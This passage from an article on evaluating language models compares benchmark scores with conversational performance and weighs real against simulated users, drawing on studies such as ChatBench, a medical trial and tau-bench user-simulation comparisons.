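Whether a gap is benchmark bias depends on what the score is meant to estimate. GPT-4o's 97% on the physics questions may be a fair estimate of its accuracy in software that sends it complete exam questions. But it is 13 points too high as an estimate of how often ChatBench's participants would answer correctly with its help.

A gap between single-question and conversation scores can also arise because conversation requires different abilities. The models Laban and colleagues tested had the knowledge to complete most of the tasks, but they also had to wait for details and abandon early assumptions. Those skills, like asking for missing details in AskBench, matter to someone choosing a chatbot but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know how much physics a model has learned.

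Finally, the user contributes to the result. Participants in ChatBench scored 79% on moral scenarios with GPT-4o, more than the model scored alone in free text, but they scored 73% without any help. Using the model therefore added about 6 points, compared with 29 in physics. For someone deciding whether to offer people a chatbot, this improvement may matter more than the model's own score or the accuracy people reach with it.

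Several comparisons can help separate these explanations:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Original question and all its pieces at once | Effect of rewording |
| All the pieces at once and the same pieces over several turns | Effect of receiving information gradually |
| Best answer the model gave in the conversation and the user's final answer | What the user did with the model's advice |
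| User with the model and user without it | How much the model helped |

No study above made all four comparisons. Laban and colleagues made the first two but had no real users. The medical trial made the last two but did not test a reworded or gradually revealed scenario without a participant.

### Real or simulated users?

Simulated users are much cheaper than human participants. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulations for about $5,000, an average of roughly 2.5 cents each, including those with only one message. ChatBench paid each participant $5 plus bonuses for 12 questions, or about 40 to 50 cents a question. But a study with people need not be very expensive. The medical trial paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Recruiting them and running the study took nearly eight weeks, which is a more serious obstacle for a company that releases models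 every few months.

The same trial shows that tests with simulated users can miss problems that real people have. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models told to act as patients with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for people, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

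The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. For the course of action, scenarios with simulated scores 10 points higher had human scores only 2 to 3.3 points higher on average, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they don't support replacing the human test with simulations.

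*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, where an AI agent has to help a customer. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more and objected less when things went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did.

The resulting error can raise or lower an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a user study on τ-bench's retail tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents scored too high with simulated users on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest ones. The simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An evaluator therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting the same number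 of points from each one.

Simulation seems to work better when the user has a narrow role. Wang and colleagues had three people replace the simulated user on 36 of InteractiveWorld's tasks, with four assistants. Each assistant's average score with the three people was within 6.5 points of its score with Gemini simulating the user. But the users' job was to follow the assistant's advice inside the simulator, and the simulated users had instructions to do so. The test did not cover people ignoring advice or explaining their problem badly, behaviors that caused much of the trouble in the medical trial.

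| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Payments, recruitment and often weeks of work | A few cents per conversation in Laban and colleagues' test |
| Realism | Real mistakes and decisions, though often on assigned tasks | Often too cooperative and too alike |
| Repeatability | Needs new participants, because people remember the questions | Easy to rerun on a new model, though conversations still vary |

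Real participants are not a perfect guide either. Those in ChatBench were answering someone else's exam questions for money, and those in the medical trial were not ill. Someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too worried to describe them well.

A small human study can make later simulations more accurate. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on the real conversations about 237 of their questions, then tested it on the other 159. For GPT-4o, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on each question rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Before training, the simulated user made too few mistakes.

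Even so, a simulated conversation does not always predict human results much better than a single-question score. For Llama, the trained simulator's correlation with human results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for Llama's free-text accuracy with no user. An evaluator should therefore check for an improvement before relying on a simulated user.
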